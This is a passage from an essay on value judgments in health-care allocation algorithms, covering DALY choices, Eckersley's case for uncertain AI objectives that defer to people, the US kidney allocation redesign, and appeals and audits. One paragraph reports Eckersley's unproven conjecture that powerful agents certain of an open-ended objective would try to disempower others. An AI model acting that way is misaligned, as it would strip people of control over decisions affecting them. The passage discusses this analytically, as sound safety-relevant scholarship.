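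Schroeder has two further doubts about keeping everything separate. First, versions of the DALY commonly contain more than a dozen value choices, and even 12 choices with two options each give 4,096 combinations, far too many to print. Second, researchers have to pick one version to discuss, and busy officials will mostly use that one. Software can reduce the first problem by showing only the combinations that change the decision. It can't do much about officials who read only the top line, which is a reason to report reversals of the decision in that line.

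### Objectives that stay uncertain

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He relies on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, involves populations like these:

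- P is a million people with excellent lives.
- Q is the same million, slightly better off, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- R has as many people as Q, all equally well off, at a level just above that of the worst-off in Q.
- S has as many people as R, each very slightly better off.

Q seems no worse than P, since everyone in P gains and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q because it is equal and the vast majority are better off. S is better than R because everyone gains. Together, these judgments imply that S is better than P. But the lives in S are still barely worth living, and most people think a million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of such lives. Any objective that ranks all four populations consistently must violate at least one of these judgments.

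Eckersley considers several responses to the theorems. Designers could say that today's systems make only small decisions, but he thinks the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and small violations can add up. They could have the system learn its objective from people, but people's own judgments contain the same conflict. They could set exchange rates between the competing aims, but he shows that the theorems still apply. Or they could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, which he thinks would be irresponsible when there is so little agreement.

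He would instead let the objective be uncertain. One version lets the system judge that neither of two outcomes is better and that they aren't equal. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Another version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more.

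Eckersley suggests a rule for acting on such probabilities. The system chooses the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose officials give a 40% chance that the right discount rate for the three programmes is zero and a 60% chance that it is 3%. They also think weights of 0.25 and 0.35 are equally likely to be right, whatever the discount rate. A then has a 20% chance of being best, B 30% and C 50%. With a required margin of 10 percentage points, the system funds C. With a margin of 30 points, it asks a person.

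The agent shouldn't simply average the scores, because maximizing the average would give it a single complete ranking again. The two weights average 0.30, at which B and C tie at every discount rate, and nobody looking at that tie would know that C is either clearly ahead or clearly behind.

Eckersley's theorems concern choices between populations of different sizes, which a hospital dividing a budget among existing patients may never face. He expects similar results for other conflicts, such as between welfare and freedom, but this is a conjecture. This limitation weakens the argument from the theorems more than the proposal itself, because officials who can't agree on a disability weight already have a reason to want an agent that asks.

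A more serious difficulty is that the agent still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a better option, and admits that none is ideal. A donated liver would spoil while a committee debated, and wasting it would be worse for every patient on the list. The probabilities and the required margin are also value judgments. An official who wanted C could set the margin at 10 points and call the agent cautious, but critics can still challenge a published margin.

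Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones usually won't. He gives reasons but no proof, and the case for asking people about disputed health decisions doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Patients and the American kidney algorithm

Asking a person moves the value judgment to whoever answers. A wide group of people rarely shares that job, but one did when the United States replaced its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* recounts how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials worked on the replacement between 2004 and 2014.

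An early proposal was to maximize the years of life gained from transplants. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, argued that this would punish people who had looked after themselves and so needed a kidney later in life. An independent analysis group had simulated the effects and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would triple, and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. According to Robinson, the committees abandoned the proposal after that meeting.

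The next version matched most kidneys to recipients by age, and critics rejected it as age discrimination. The final version gives the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and allocates the rest mostly by waiting time. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis. The earlier rule counted from the date a patient joined the list, which favoured people with good access to health care. After the change, racial gaps in the chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly.

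Patients in Britain complained that the liver score counted too few of a young person's future years, while a patient in Dallas complained that the proposed score would count too many. Public participation therefore doesn't lead to one correct objective. Robinson thinks participating helped people form opinions they didn't have at the start, and that they accepted a compromise without fully agreeing, partly because the process wore them down.

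The process also took a decade, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in place during that time. Some of the delay may have been avoidable. For instance, the new way of counting waiting time didn't depend on the argument about life years, so it might have come earlier. A quicker process has drawbacks too. The liver score took about half as long to introduce, and patients were still disputing its five-year limit in 2025.

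Who takes part affects the result. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports on a later attempt to set priorities for allocating kidneys. Participants compared eight considerations in pairs, such as medical urgency against waiting time, and said how much more important one was than the other. Of the 431 participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the general public or others. Medical urgency ranked first overall, but the weights varied between groups.

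Larkin gives the results both for all participants together and with the six groups weighted equally. Equal weighting prevents the professionals from dominating, but it makes about four members of the public count as much as about 280 professionals. Either method reflects a choice about how to combine participants' views. The organizers also chose the eight considerations beforehand, so participants could weigh them but could add others only in the comments.

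### Appeals and who can bring them

Even a long consultation can miss something important. The kidney debate hardly touched on geography, although the analysis group's figures showed that where patients lived affected their chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther from the donor than she was. Robinson says that within days the courts forced the transplant network to replace its fixed zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

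Holman could sue because the rule was plainly hurting her. Many people affected by an objective are in a weaker position, such as patients who can't tell that spending on a new drug delayed their own care. People with poor access to health care may never get onto a transplant list, so even a perfect audit of the allocation algorithm would miss them. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) reports three medical researchers' criticism that patients and families have no part in deciding who is eligible.

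Appeals by individuals can also be unfair to people who aren't present. If a patient with a good lawyer wins a liver, somebody else on the list loses it. A clinician can safely correct a wrong blood result, and a panel can consider whether a formula suits an unusual illness. But a complaint that the rule itself is unfair should lead to a review of the rule for everyone that considers the reversals and the effects on each group. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reward report could name a group with the power to demand an audit. That would let a patient organisation challenge a time horizon without first finding a patient it had harmed.

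Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough for such a group. The kidney formulas were public, but they ran to pages of rules, and Robinson had to talk to the people involved to understand them. The independent analysts helped because they did the analysis once and shared it, so patients didn't have to hire statisticians to take part.

Analysts and auditors have values of their own. Alexandrova points out that researchers who try to stay neutral by reporting only what follows if a given definition of wellbeing is right still have to choose which definitions to test. An auditor who tried discount rates from 1.5% to 3.5% on the three programmes, with a weight of 0.25, would find that B always wins and might report that the rate makes no difference. Somebody who thinks future health should count in full, which means a rate of 0%, would strongly disagree.

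This bias can hide a reversal, but a false reversal is hard to report because anyone with the figures can check the arithmetic. So a report that the winner changes deserves more trust than a report that it doesn't. Auditors should publish the ranges they tried, and people who disagree with them should be able to have the agent run other ranges.
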